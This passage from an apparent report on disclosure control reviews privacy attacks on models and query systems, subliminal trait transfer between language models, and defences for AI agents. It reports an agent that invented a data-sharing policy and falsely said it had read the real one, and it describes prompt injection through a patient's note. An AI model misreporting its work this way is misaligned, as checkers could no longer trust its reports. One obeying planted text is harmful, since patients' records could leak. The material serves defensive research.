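An average can also hide a serious risk to a few people. An attack might recognise 20 of the 1,000 people in the training data with certainty and guess about everyone else. It would be right 50.5% of the time, which looks like chance. The AUC, a common summary of such tests, is the probability that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and this attack would get 0.51.

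DARE UK therefore advises checkers not to rely on averages alone, and to check how many members the attack can identify while wrongly naming very few non-members. An attacker who guessed at random and wrongly named one non-member in 1,000 would also name about one member in 1,000. Here the attack names 20 members and no non-members.

Attribute inference is an attempt to fill in a missing fact about someone. In one of DARE UK's examples, an attacker knows that a member of parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker queries a health model many times and learns that the politician is very probably overweight and has slightly high blood pressure.

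The right comparison for this test is usually the model's accuracy for similar people outside the training data, rather than 50%, because a good model should make such predictions well for anyone. If it gets the weight category right for 70% of people in the training data and 69% of similar people outside it, the attacker has mainly learned a medical pattern. If the figures are 90% and 70%, the model is revealing something about the people whose records trained it. A checker who tested only people in the training data could wrongly conclude that a useful model was leaking their information.

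### Recommendations and tools

GRAIMATTER's recommendations begin before the researcher has trained anything. The data holder and the researcher should agree on which attributes are sensitive, and the data holder should set some people's records aside. It has to divide the data by person, because one patient may have several hospital visits and so several rows. When the researcher asks to release a model, the staff should:

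- run it on the records set aside, since much worse results than the researcher reported are a sign of overfitting
- compare the size of the file with the size of the training data, and ask for an explanation if they are similar
- read the training code
- accept only common file types that staff can open and inspect
- carry out membership and attribute attacks.

The size check would catch the regression file with the patients' rows in it. It works less well for large neural networks, which can legitimately have more parameters than there are people in the data. The attacks are the most informative check, but they take skill. DARE UK thinks a few days' training might be enough for someone already very experienced in machine learning, and suggests that centres share experts.

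The project recommended these precautions even though its literature search found no case of a data breach from a trained model. DARE UK attributed the absence of cases partly to how new such models were in health research. The recommendations do not cover medical images or the comparison of several models trained on data from the same people.

GRAIMATTER also produced "safe wrappers", which do for model training roughly what ACRO does for tables. They warn about risky settings, run attacks on the model, and write a report for the checker. They can also detect whether someone has altered the model since training. The SACRO project went on to develop similar tools. Its software report, *SACRO* (2023), describes a program that coordinates the attacks and gives staff a recommendation. The wrappers help an honest researcher fix a model before submitting it. For untrusted code, staff would need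 to repeat the attacks outside the author's session, as they would with ACRO's tests.

According to DARE UK's *SACRO*, the current phase of the project runs until March 2027, and four research projects are trying out the tools. As with ACRO, people make the final decision. That is sensible for models, because whether 20 recognisable people are too many depends on what information the data contain about them.

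*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest guidance, a framework called RELEASE-AI with six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements specifies who is responsible for an action and whether they must, should or could take it. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so a centre could spend little time checking a small model of commuting patterns and much more on a neural network trained on psychiatric notes. These tiers address a practical weakness of the earlier recommendations, since few centres have the staff to attack every model thoroughly.

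### Release, host, add noise or refuse

Once the tests are done, the data holder has four main options:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model file | Others can examine and reuse the model | Attackers can study every parameter and run as many tests as they like |
| Keep the file and answer queries | Fewer restrictions on the type of model, so it may be more accurate | Someone has to run and protect the service |
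| Train with differential privacy, then release | A mathematical limit on what the model reveals about one person | Lower accuracy, and little protection for large groups |
| Refuse | The model reveals nothing outside the centre | Nobody outside can use it |

DARE UK has no preference between releasing a tested model and limiting queries to it. If queries are limited, a hospital might send a patient's details to a secure web service and get back a prediction. The service can restrict who sends queries and how often, and an outside party should test whether those limits hold. Building the model into software that counts its own queries gives weaker protection, because someone who has the software can tamper with it.

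Differential privacy means adding random noise in training so that no one person's record makes much difference to the model. DARE UK highly recommends it, or training on aggregated data, for methods that store records and for deep neural networks. But the same document says that the noise needed for acceptable privacy typically reduces accuracy too much. A centre that acted on both points might approve few neural networks for open release. Staff should also choose the random seed for the noise, since a researcher who knew the seed could reproduce the noise.

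A researcher whose model is refused release can usually still publish how well it performed. Those figures are ordinary statistics, and a checker can test them in the usual way. For a model that only a few hospitals need, a query service seems the best choice. Open release is easier to justify when the model is small, the training data cover many people and the attacks do no better than chance, even for the most exposed individuals.

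### Hostile training code

Membership and attribute attacks exploit what a model reveals by accident. GRAIMATTER also considered researchers who might hide data in a model on purpose, which is one reason it wants staff to read the training code. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a scenario in which the training code's author wants the data. A company runs the code on its own records, in a secure environment that the code's author cannot see or contact. After finding that the model is accurate enough on fresh data, the company either publishes it or lets people query it.

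Song and colleagues showed that such a model can work normally while holding a large part of its training data. One model that sorted messages by subject was right about 80.6% of the time, whether or not 70% of its training documents were hidden in it. Those documents took up about 57 million bits, more than 20,000 times the capacity of the wage table's spare digits. Hiding data in another model, which classified photographs as showing a man or a woman, lowered its accuracy from 97.4% to 96.9%. Song and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of 17 faces from that model using only queries.

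Most of the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The largest loss was in a face recognition model, whose accuracy fell from 90.1% to 86.4%. Even that loss might go unnoticed, because a data holder who has only the hostile version doesn't know how accurate a normally trained one would have been.

Some of this hidden content is easy to destroy. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the least important digits of every parameter with random noise, which has the same effect as rounding a table and does not harm the predictions. Content hidden by other techniques survives this. Some of these techniques leave an unusual pattern in the parameters, but the data holder would have to know what a normal pattern looks like, and one technique left no visible trace. Song and colleagues tell data holders to demand the training code, but accept that a reader may miss the malicious part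 because it can resemble standard practice.

GRAIMATTER later added more specific checks. Staff should confirm that the code does not add training records without prior agreement, and that it treats all records the same way. They should also keep a copy of the whole training process for later audits. The membership test is less helpful here because content in the spare digits doesn't change the predictions, so an attack that uses only predictions will not find it.

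A data holder could also ask for the smallest model that is accurate enough for the job. When Song and colleagues varied the size of a face classifier, the smaller versions were about as accurate but held much less hidden information. Query limits would have slowed the theft of the faces, since each answer revealed one bit and each face took about 10,000 queries. But extracting a yes-or-no fact about one person might take only one query.

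The strongest defence is for the data holder to train the model with its own code, letting the researcher choose only from a list of standard methods and settings. This also makes a claim of differential privacy more credible than if the only evidence were the researcher's own program. However, researchers then can't try new training methods, which may have been the purpose of the research.

### Synthetic data

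A researcher may ask to release synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. The program that generates these records is itself a trained model, and if it has overfitted badly it may reproduce real records, even though no synthetic record is supposed to describe a real person. DARE UK therefore advises treating synthetic data as personal data and testing the generator as strictly as any other model. Releasing the generator is riskier than releasing a model that makes one kind of prediction, because a generator has to represent the whole dataset.

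Another risk arises when a language model writes the dataset and someone uses it to train another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything else.
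3. The researchers train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student whose numbers came from a teacher without the instruction.

The student often prefers owls. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with ten other animals and confirmed the general finding. They also tried politicians, and one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

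The original work found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, the model both started from. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives an example with a skill instead of a preference. The teacher had learned to count letters, then wrote answers to ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, up from about 27%. A student with a different base model got 9.5%, and its control got 9.3%. Direct training on counting letters raised the second student to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

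The condition has exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, transfers between models more readily. Those answers seem to contain faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often notice by reading the answers, even after a filter has removed every answer it flagged as suspicious.

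The effect also varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, one of their three models, and a weaker effect when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers deliberately gave the teachers preferences, and that traits that arise naturally may behave differently.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. With about 26,000 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named cats 87% of the time, while a fully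 trained student did so only 3% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference with far more data. Feng and colleagues are more persuasive on this point because they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each setup.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that a student's test results can depend on whether the test begins the same way as its training. One student named wolves in about 50% of its replies when the test began with the same standard introduction as its training, but in only 13% without an introduction. The figure before training was 9%. A recipient who tested the student without the introduction could easily conclude that nothing had passed to it.

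The main lesson for a checker is that a dataset can pass every content filter and still change a model trained on it. When van der Weijden and colleagues used a simple statistical classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it got an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a keyword search would find nothing. Limiting the room for hidden content may not help either. The effect was stronger when the teacher could use only one-digit numbers than when it could use three-digit ones.

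The data holder therefore needs to know where a dataset came from as well as what it contains. If a language model wrote any of it, the request should identify the model and include its instructions. The data holder could also regenerate the data with its own copy of a model and its own instructions, much as it would recompute a table. Recipients can reduce the risk by training a model from a different family and comparing it with a control.

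None of this applies to a table that ordinary statistical software calculated from real records. The subliminal learning experiments also passed on preferences and a skill, not confidential facts about particular people, so for now they are better evidence that hidden payloads could travel this way than that records could leak.

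## Limiting what many outputs reveal together

Suppose a researcher publishes the average salary of a company's 25 staff, which is £40,000. A second table leaves out one person and gives an average of £39,000 for the other 24. Both tables pass a threshold of ten, and nobody's salary dominates either total. But the first total is 25 × £40,000, or £1,000,000, and the second is 24 × £39,000, or £936,000, so the person left out earns the difference, £64,000.

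An honest researcher can easily make this kind of differencing possible, for example by dropping someone with a missing age between a conference talk and the final paper. Rounding helps only if it is coarse. If the researcher rounds both averages to the nearest £100, a reader can still place the salary between £61,550 and £66,450. Rounding to the nearest £1,000 widens the range to £39,500–£88,500.

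### Why checkers rarely compare outputs

Even if each of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory's 2,500 requests a year had contained only one table, checking every pair would have meant more than three million comparisons. Some disclosures may also require combining three or more tables, or combining a table with one that a different centre released from the same data.

Without a list of the people behind each figure, the checker can't tell whether two tables of 25 and 24 people have 24 people in common or none. Statistics agencies have software such as tauArgus for protecting tables, but as Preen and colleagues point out, someone must first describe each table to it. That effort can be worthwhile for tables an agency produces every year, but seldom is for research.

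Centres mostly try to make differencing less likely. They train researchers to request few outputs and keep the same categories throughout, and they set thresholds high enough to leave some margin. This seems adequate for honest research, since a reader would have to notice two overlapping tables and know who was missing from one, but it does little against an author who creates such tables on purpose.

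A data holder could go further by storing, inside the secure environment, a list of the people behind every released figure. A program could then flag any two groups that differ by fewer than ten people, which would catch the salary example. Larger combinations of figures are much harder to check. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) notes that detecting malicious sets of queries is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of queries grows.

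### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

Enough statistics about a group can reveal every member's data. Suppose one count shows that exactly one of Ann and Bob has an illness, and another shows that both Bob and Carol have it. Then Bob and Carol must be ill and Ann must be well. A computer can solve the same kind of puzzle for hundreds of people using thousands of counts.

An attacker with enough answers can rebuild most of a database even if the counts contain small errors, as Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. "Small" here means small compared with the square root of the number of people in the database. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three people would offer little protection.

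The attacker needs counts for many different groups, ideally chosen at random. A paper with a few tables by age and region does not provide these, so the result matters more for services that answer thousands of queries.

### Averaging out the noise in TableBuilder

TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for making census tables, adds a small random error to each count and hides very small counts. Two requests that cover exactly the same people get the same error, so repeating a request doesn't help remove it. Asghar and Kaafar got round this by asking different questions whose answers add up to the same number.

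To find the population of a suburb, for example, an attacker can divide its age groups into two sets, request a count for each set and add the two counts. Dividing the age groups differently gives the same true total with new errors. Twelve age groups allow 2,047 such divisions. If each error is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the sum of two errors has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 200 sums reduces this to 0.14, so rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact population.

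An attacker can find a hidden count by differencing. They work out the exact size of a large group with and without the few people of interest, then subtract one from the other.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on artificial records instead of the real census, using an interface built on the same algorithm. With 400 queries per category, they recovered all 107 counts, including six that the tool had hidden. With 100, they recovered 104.

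The Bureau acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It planned to limit each user's queries, give unregistered guests less detail and monitor the usage logs. These measures would make an attack slower and riskier, but the query limit would have to be very low, since 100 queries per category were nearly enough for the attack to succeed. Asghar and Kaafar would instead add more noise as the number of queries grows. To protect against their attack, the noise must about double when the number of queries quadruples.

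Fixed tables can have the same weakness. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) explains that averaging works against any noise of constant variance if the published tables contain enough independent versions of the same statistic. Microdata.no also repeats the same noise for the same count, so its operators have reason to test it against this attack. Its minimum population of 1,000 does make small groups harder to isolate.

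### Diffix and its patches

Aircloak's commercial query system, Diffix, was designed to answer unlimited queries with little noise. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) describes an attempt to find out which loans in a Czech bank's data had a particular status.

They knew the clients' identification numbers and used arithmetic on these to select nearly random groups. They asked 3,500 queries about a range containing 73 loans, and Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each answer. They then used a standard optimisation method to find the set of loan statuses that best fitted all the answers. This gave the correct status for every loan, both in that range and in three others of 110 to 142 loans. Aircloak said it had fixed the problem by restricting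 the query language.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses Diffix's noise to infer a fact about one person, such as whether they have a certain illness. Diffix calculates part of its noise from the list of people a query selects. The attacker writes two queries that select the same people unless the target has the illness. They then add a condition that excludes no one to both queries, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults, and repeat this with other such conditions. The gap between the two answers varies if the target is ill, but hardly changes if the target is well, because both answers then get the same new noise.

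In simulations of Diffix on four datasets, this attack was correct for 91% to 97% of the people it judged vulnerable, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version that needed at most 32 queries was 91.7% accurate but worked on only 55.4% of people. So even a strict limit on queries would not have protected everyone.

Diffix's makers had objected that real datasets rarely met the assumptions of an earlier version of the attack. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the version described here, which checks whether its assumptions hold before guessing. That seems to answer the objection well, though the attacker still has to know several facts about the target.

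Each new version of Diffix blocked known attacks, and researchers then found others. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) automated the search for attacks, ran 18 times faster than the previous automatic method, and found ways round some of the patches. All the known attacks depended on queries with conditions, which the version called Elm no longer allows. Stevanoski and colleagues think this restriction drastically reduces Elm's general usefulness.

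### The covariance attack on DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD, the system that analyses data at several institutions without moving them, blocks many revealing commands. But it used to let analysts upload their own columns of numbers and calculate the covariance between such a column and a confidential one. Covariance measures how two variables vary together. For n people with confidential values x and uploaded values y, it is:

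Cov(x, y) = (Σxᵢyᵢ − n × mean(x) × mean(y)) / (n − 1)

The attacker knows y and can request the mean of x, so they can work out Σxᵢyᵢ, a sum of everyone's confidential values with weights the attacker chose. Suppose there are two people. If weights of 1 and 2 give a sum of 70, and weights of 3 and 1 give 110, the values must be 30 and 20. With n people, n suitable columns of weights give n equations for the n unknown values.

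Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, used this method to recover the body mass index of all 250 people in an artificial dataset, with a largest error of about two trillionths. DataSHIELD's minimum sample sizes didn't prevent this because every covariance was calculated from all 250 people's data. The researchers also showed that adding random noise would not be enough, since an attacker could repeat the procedure and average the results.

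The attackers and DataSHIELD's developers then worked out together which functions to block. According to Avraam and colleagues, whose team includes two of the attackers, the default setting now blocks functions that known attacks of this kind use. It still allows functions that select subsets, which an analyst could use for differencing. The default minimum subset is three people, so groups of 25 and 24 would both pass. A data holder can choose a stricter setting that also blocks the subset functions, but researchers routinely need to select subsets.

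DataSHIELD also keeps a permanent log of commands. An attack with several steps may leave a recognisable pattern, and the developers are working on software to detect and block such attacks in real time. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* reports no known malicious attack of this kind, and argues that the logs would make it easy to identify the culprit after a serious breach. The logs are useful once somebody suspects a breach, but UK Biobank's experience suggests that a breach may go unsuspected.

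### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much all the answers together can reveal about one person, without anyone having to foresee the attack. A method M, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. P means probability, and ε (epsilon) is a number the data holder chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.72 times.

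An ordinary checker has to guess what readers might already know. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, argue that a rigorous account of privacy must include such outside information, for instance from newspapers and medical studies. The formula holds whatever a reader knows, even if the reader has everyone's records except the target's.

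Suppose 42 people in a database have an illness, and the data holder wants to publish the number with ε = 0.5. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the usual method adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, or 2. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero. If the draw is 3, the published count is 45. The error is no more than 6 in 95% of cases.

If the target were well, the true count would be 41 and the published 45 would be off by 4. An error of 3 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as an error of 4. A reader who knew everyone else's status and thought there was a 50% chance that the target was ill should now put that chance at about 62%.

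### The privacy budget

Each further release may reveal a little more, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. The privacy budget is the largest total the data holder allows. With a budget of 1, the data holder can publish two counts at ε = 0.5, or ten at ε = 0.1. Each of the ten counts would be much less accurate, with an error of up to 30 in 95% of cases. When the budget runs out, the data holder must stop answering queries that use those records.

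The budget deals with the salary example without anyone having to compare the tables. If the data holder caps salaries at £100,000 and uses a budget of 0.5 for each table, the noise in each total has a scale of £200,000. Someone can still subtract one total from the other, but the result will typically be wrong by hundreds of thousands of pounds.

The guarantee depends on what the budget covers. Stevanoski and colleagues mention services from Amazon and LinkedIn that reset their budgets every month. A data holder that used a budget of 1 each month on the same people would have used 12 in a year, and the limit in the formula would be e^12, or about 163,000, which is hardly a limit. Google Maps has protected single events instead of everything about a user. In health research, the equivalent would be protecting one hospital visit when a patient may have had thirty.

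### Airavat and GUPT

Differential privacy can also limit what untrusted code reveals, even if nobody reads the code. Airavat, which Roy and colleagues presented in 2010, applies it to large computations spread over many machines. The analyst's program reads the records and produces numbers within a range declared in advance. Airavat changes any number outside that range to one within it, and its own trusted code then sums the numbers and adds noise scaled to that range. Access controls prevent the analyst's program from sending the records elsewhere.

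For example, a program might be supposed to produce 1 for each patient with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. A dishonest author could make it produce 1,000,000 when it finds a certain politician's record. Airavat would reduce that to 1, and the noise would hide the difference. However, the analyst can combine the numbers only in ways the trusted code supports.

GUPT, which Mohan and colleagues presented in 2012, can run an analysis program without changing it. It divides the records into blocks, runs the program separately on each block, and forces every answer into a set range. It then averages the answers and adds noise. Each person's record is in only one block, so it can affect only one answer.

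This flexibility can require much more noise. Suppose GUPT divides 10,000 people into 100 blocks to estimate an average salary between zero and £100,000. One person could change a block's answer by £100,000 and the final average by £1,000, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of £1,000. If trusted code calculated the average directly, one person could change it by only £10, and the noise would be a hundred times smaller. Small blocks also work badly for some analyses, such as studies of a rare disease, because many blocks may contain nobody who has it. Gadotti and colleagues add that systems of this type, including Airavat and GUPT, are limited in ease of use and in joining datasets.

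### Side channels

The noise protects only the answer. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan showed in 2011 that untrusted queries could leak information from such systems in other ways:

- **Time:** the program pauses for a minute if it finds the politician's record, and the analyst notices the delay.
- **Memory:** the program remembers that it has seen the record and changes its results for everyone after that, so one person affects far more than the noise allows for.
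- **Budget:** the program spends extra budget if it finds the record, and the analyst checks how much is left.

These are covert channels in Lampson's sense, and leaking a single yes-or-no answer through them is enough to break the differential privacy guarantee. Haeberlen and colleagues proposed fixing the time for each step and the amount of privacy budget used before the program sees any data. A step that runs too long would return a default value. GUPT similarly runs the program on each block of data in isolation and stops it at a time limit. A data holder who adopts differential privacy for untrusted code therefore still needs to run that code in a closed environment.

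### Objections from researchers

The main objection to differential privacy is the loss of accuracy. Huth and colleagues found that it would stop their attack but also prevent ordinary research. A single covariance used up even the largest privacy budget they considered, about 1.1, and they concluded that the method was impractical for standard linear models. They added up the budget used by separate functions, so a method designed to release a whole regression at once might do better. Their result is still a serious warning for small studies, since most papers report far more than one covariance.

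Results for rare groups are the least accurate because the noise does not shrink with the group. With salaries capped at £100,000 and ε = 0.5, the average for 25,000 people would be within about £24 of the truth in 95% of cases. For the company with 25 staff, the margin would be about £24,000. A researcher studying a rare disease could reasonably call such a figure useless. The data holder can merge groups or use more of the privacy budget on the important ones, but cannot give every small group both an accurate answer and strong protection.

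Researchers can at least allow for the noise in their analysis. Cameron (2023), in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints*, accounted for TableBuilder's random errors in a statistical model of small areas. This gives more realistic estimates of uncertainty but cannot restore all the lost detail. Cameron also found that the published documents did not fully explain how the tool generates its noise. Differential privacy has an advantage here because the data holder can publish the method and the amount of noise without weakening the privacy guarantee.

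A researcher exploring data may try fifty models before choosing one, and a query service would count all fifty against the privacy budget. In a research data centre, the researcher can explore the real records inside, and only the results that leave count against the budget. Asghar and Kaafar suggest something similar for trusted TableBuilder users, such as journalists, who would get exact figures and protect only what they publish. This is a sensible compromise, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover the choice of model, which may itself depend on one person's record.

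A validation server avoids most of this exploration on real data. Researchers develop their analysis on synthetic records, then submit the finished program to the server, which runs it on the real records and returns the results after adding noise or after an ordinary disclosure check. The US Census Bureau has offered such a service for synthetic versions of some of its data, with staff reviewing the results before release. If there is a privacy budget, only the final run has to use it.

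Synthetic records may not contain an unusual pattern that a researcher would have noticed in the real data. If the first real results are surprising, the researcher will want to change the program and run it again, and each extra run produces another output. A validation server therefore works best when researchers know fairly well what they want to test.

Differential privacy has appealed most to organisations that publish many statistics about large populations. Cohen and Nissim report that the US Census Bureau chose it for the 2020 census largely because its older methods might not withstand reconstruction. In 2025, DataSHIELD's developers still listed advanced forms of it as future work, and recommended that a person check results before publication. For a centre whose researchers publish a few papers a year, limiting the number of outputs and keeping categories consistent seems a better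 use of effort. A service that answers thousands of similar queries has a much stronger case for a privacy budget, especially if it doesn't trust the people asking.

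## Screening the outputs of AI agents

A hospital group wants to know whether patients who go home on a Friday are more likely to be back within 30 days. One of its doctors gives the question to an AI agent, which works in a closed environment on the records of 52,000 hospital stays by 40,000 patients. A few hours later, the agent asks to release five items:

- a table of readmissions by ward and day of discharge
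- a regression that estimates how the chance of readmission varies with the day, the ward and the patient's circumstances
- the 600-line script behind both
- a two-page written report
- a fitted model that estimates a new patient's risk.

The hospital wants to publish as much of this as it safely can. Nobody has attacked the agent, and all five items look like ordinary work.

### Deciding the five items

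The smallest cell in the table shows 12 readmissions to the eye ward after a Friday discharge, which is above the threshold of ten. But the hospital's own program counts patients instead of stays, and its count is only eight because one man came back five times. Under fixed rules, the hospital refuses the table or merges the eye ward with another. A checker with discretion might release it, since eight people among several hundred patients discharged on a Friday would be hard to identify. That would be worth doing only if somebody needs separate figures for the eye ward, and the doctor can explain that need better than the agent can.

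The regression has 30 coefficients, so it easily passes the test of residual degrees of freedom. One variable marks patients discharged to a prison, and all three of these patients returned to hospital. When everyone in a group has the same yes-or-no outcome, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and statistical software typically prints a very large number with an even larger standard error. A reader who recognises this pattern learns that everyone discharged to the prison returned to hospital. Checkers usually treat coefficients as safe, so a busy one could miss this. A fixed rule requiring at least ten patients to share each characteristic would always catch it.

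The script contains a list of 40 ten-digit patient numbers, labelled "duplicates to exclude". The label is probably accurate, but releasing the script would still reveal the patient numbers. A rule against long lists of numbers would block the release. Alternatively, a programmer could ask for the list to be moved to a file that isn't released, then read the rest of the code. That could take longer than checking both the table and the regression, so the hospital should not release the script unless someone outside needs it.

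Fixed rules are of little use for the written report. A program could check that every figure in the report also appears in an approved table, but it would miss the sentence "a very elderly man returned to the eye ward again and again last winter", which contains no figures but could identify the patient. Under fixed rules, the hospital would therefore have to refuse all free text. If it relied on judgement instead, someone who knows the hospital would read every line and send the report back because of that sentence. The doctor could also write her own report from the released figures, which may be quicker than checking the agent's.

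The model is the hardest item to screen. Under fixed rules, the model file stays inside, and other hospitals can send in a patient's details and get back "low", "medium" or "high". If the decision is left to judgement, a specialist retrains the model with the hospital's own code and attacks it. If the attack picks out 15 of the 40,000 patients with near certainty, the specialist has to decide whether that is too many, given that an attacker would learn that these people had been in hospital.

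| Item | Fixed rules | Judgement | Who decides, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Refuse, or merge wards | Release if the doctor makes the case | A program, from its own count of patients; a checker for exceptions |
| Regression | Refuse until the prison variable is gone | The same, if the checker notices | A program, from the number of patients behind each variable |
| Script | Refuse | Release without the list, if anyone needs it | A programmer, from the code and the log of commands |
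| Report | Refuse | Return for correction | Someone who knows the hospital, from the text and the approved figures |
| Model | Keep inside and answer queries | Depends on the attacks | A specialist, from a retrained copy |

None of the evidence in the last column is the agent's own account of its work.

### How often agents leak

The example is invented, but tests have found agents making comparable mistakes. In a joint exercise published in January 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart each ran 11 everyday tasks ten times with each of three unnamed models, for a total of 660 runs. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every applicable safety condition, such as keeping access keys out of emails.

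| Model | Fully safe (Singapore) | Fully safe (Korea) | Fully safe and correct (Singapore) | Fully safe and correct (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Larger, open | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Smaller, open | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes tested the same models, and they attribute the gap between their results to differences in set-up and in the software around the models. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would leak in a particular hospital. The rates also overstate the agents' failures in one respect, because a whole run counted as a failure if the agent missed a single condition. In Singapore the best model met 84% of the individual conditions. Some failures came from gaps in the conditions, or from a judging model that counted reading sensitive data as a leak. Newer agents probably do better, but a data holder should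 not assume that agents' faulty outputs will be as rare as the roughly 5% of requests that the Virtual Microdata Laboratory refused.

One agent could not open the file with the company's data-sharing policy. It made up a policy, followed it, and reported that it had read the real one. A checker who relied on that report would have believed that the output complied with the company's policy.

The exercise also gives reason for caution about using a language model as the final checker. When people rechecked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the judging model on safety 18% of the time at both institutes.

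### Tracking where data came from

Text in the data can also mislead an agent into leaking information. A note in one patient's file might contain an instruction for any AI reader to add names to the report. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, limit what such text can do by tracking the origin of each piece of data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) links both to information-flow control, an older field of computer security whose rules can depend on a value's origin and destination as well as its content.

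CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the agent's work between two language models. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe the design, which works roughly like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
2. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value, such as a diagnosis code. It cannot change the program.
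3. The system attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, for example to send a file, the system checks these records against a policy.

The patient's note might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong code, but it cannot add a step that sends out names.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets an agent plan one step at a time. It labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data keep the restrictions of all their sources. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read the ward records, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the laboratory results, only Ben and Cara may read a table made from both. FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable that the agent can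 pass on without reading. Its policies can block an important action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it, and can stop data from going to anyone without permission to read them.

Labels cannot replace an output check. Everyone may read a published table, but only a few people may read the records behind it, so a strict label policy would block every statistic the hospital wants to publish. Somebody has to decide whether a table of 40,000 patients is harmless even though each record is confidential, and that requires the threshold and the other disclosure tests. Labels are more useful for ensuring that no output bypasses the check and that text in the records does not determine what the agent submits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also notes that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer, and suggests adding a separate audit.

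Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the data. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), which each present a newer defence, report much lower scores for CaMeL from their own later tests. The table includes Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, which resembles CaMeL but also labels results that an agent saves for later jobs.

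| Tested by | System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 61% |
| *Kairos* | No defence | 28.3% | 87% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40% |
| *Kairos* | Kairos | 1.3% | 85% |
| Girrens and Wang | SPA | 0% | 29% |

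The tests used different language models, so only results from the same test are comparable. The completion rates for FIDES and the undefended system it was compared with are averages over the four groups of tasks. Developers of rival systems have a reason to make CaMeL look bad, but two such teams found that almost no attacks on it succeeded and that it completed far fewer tasks.

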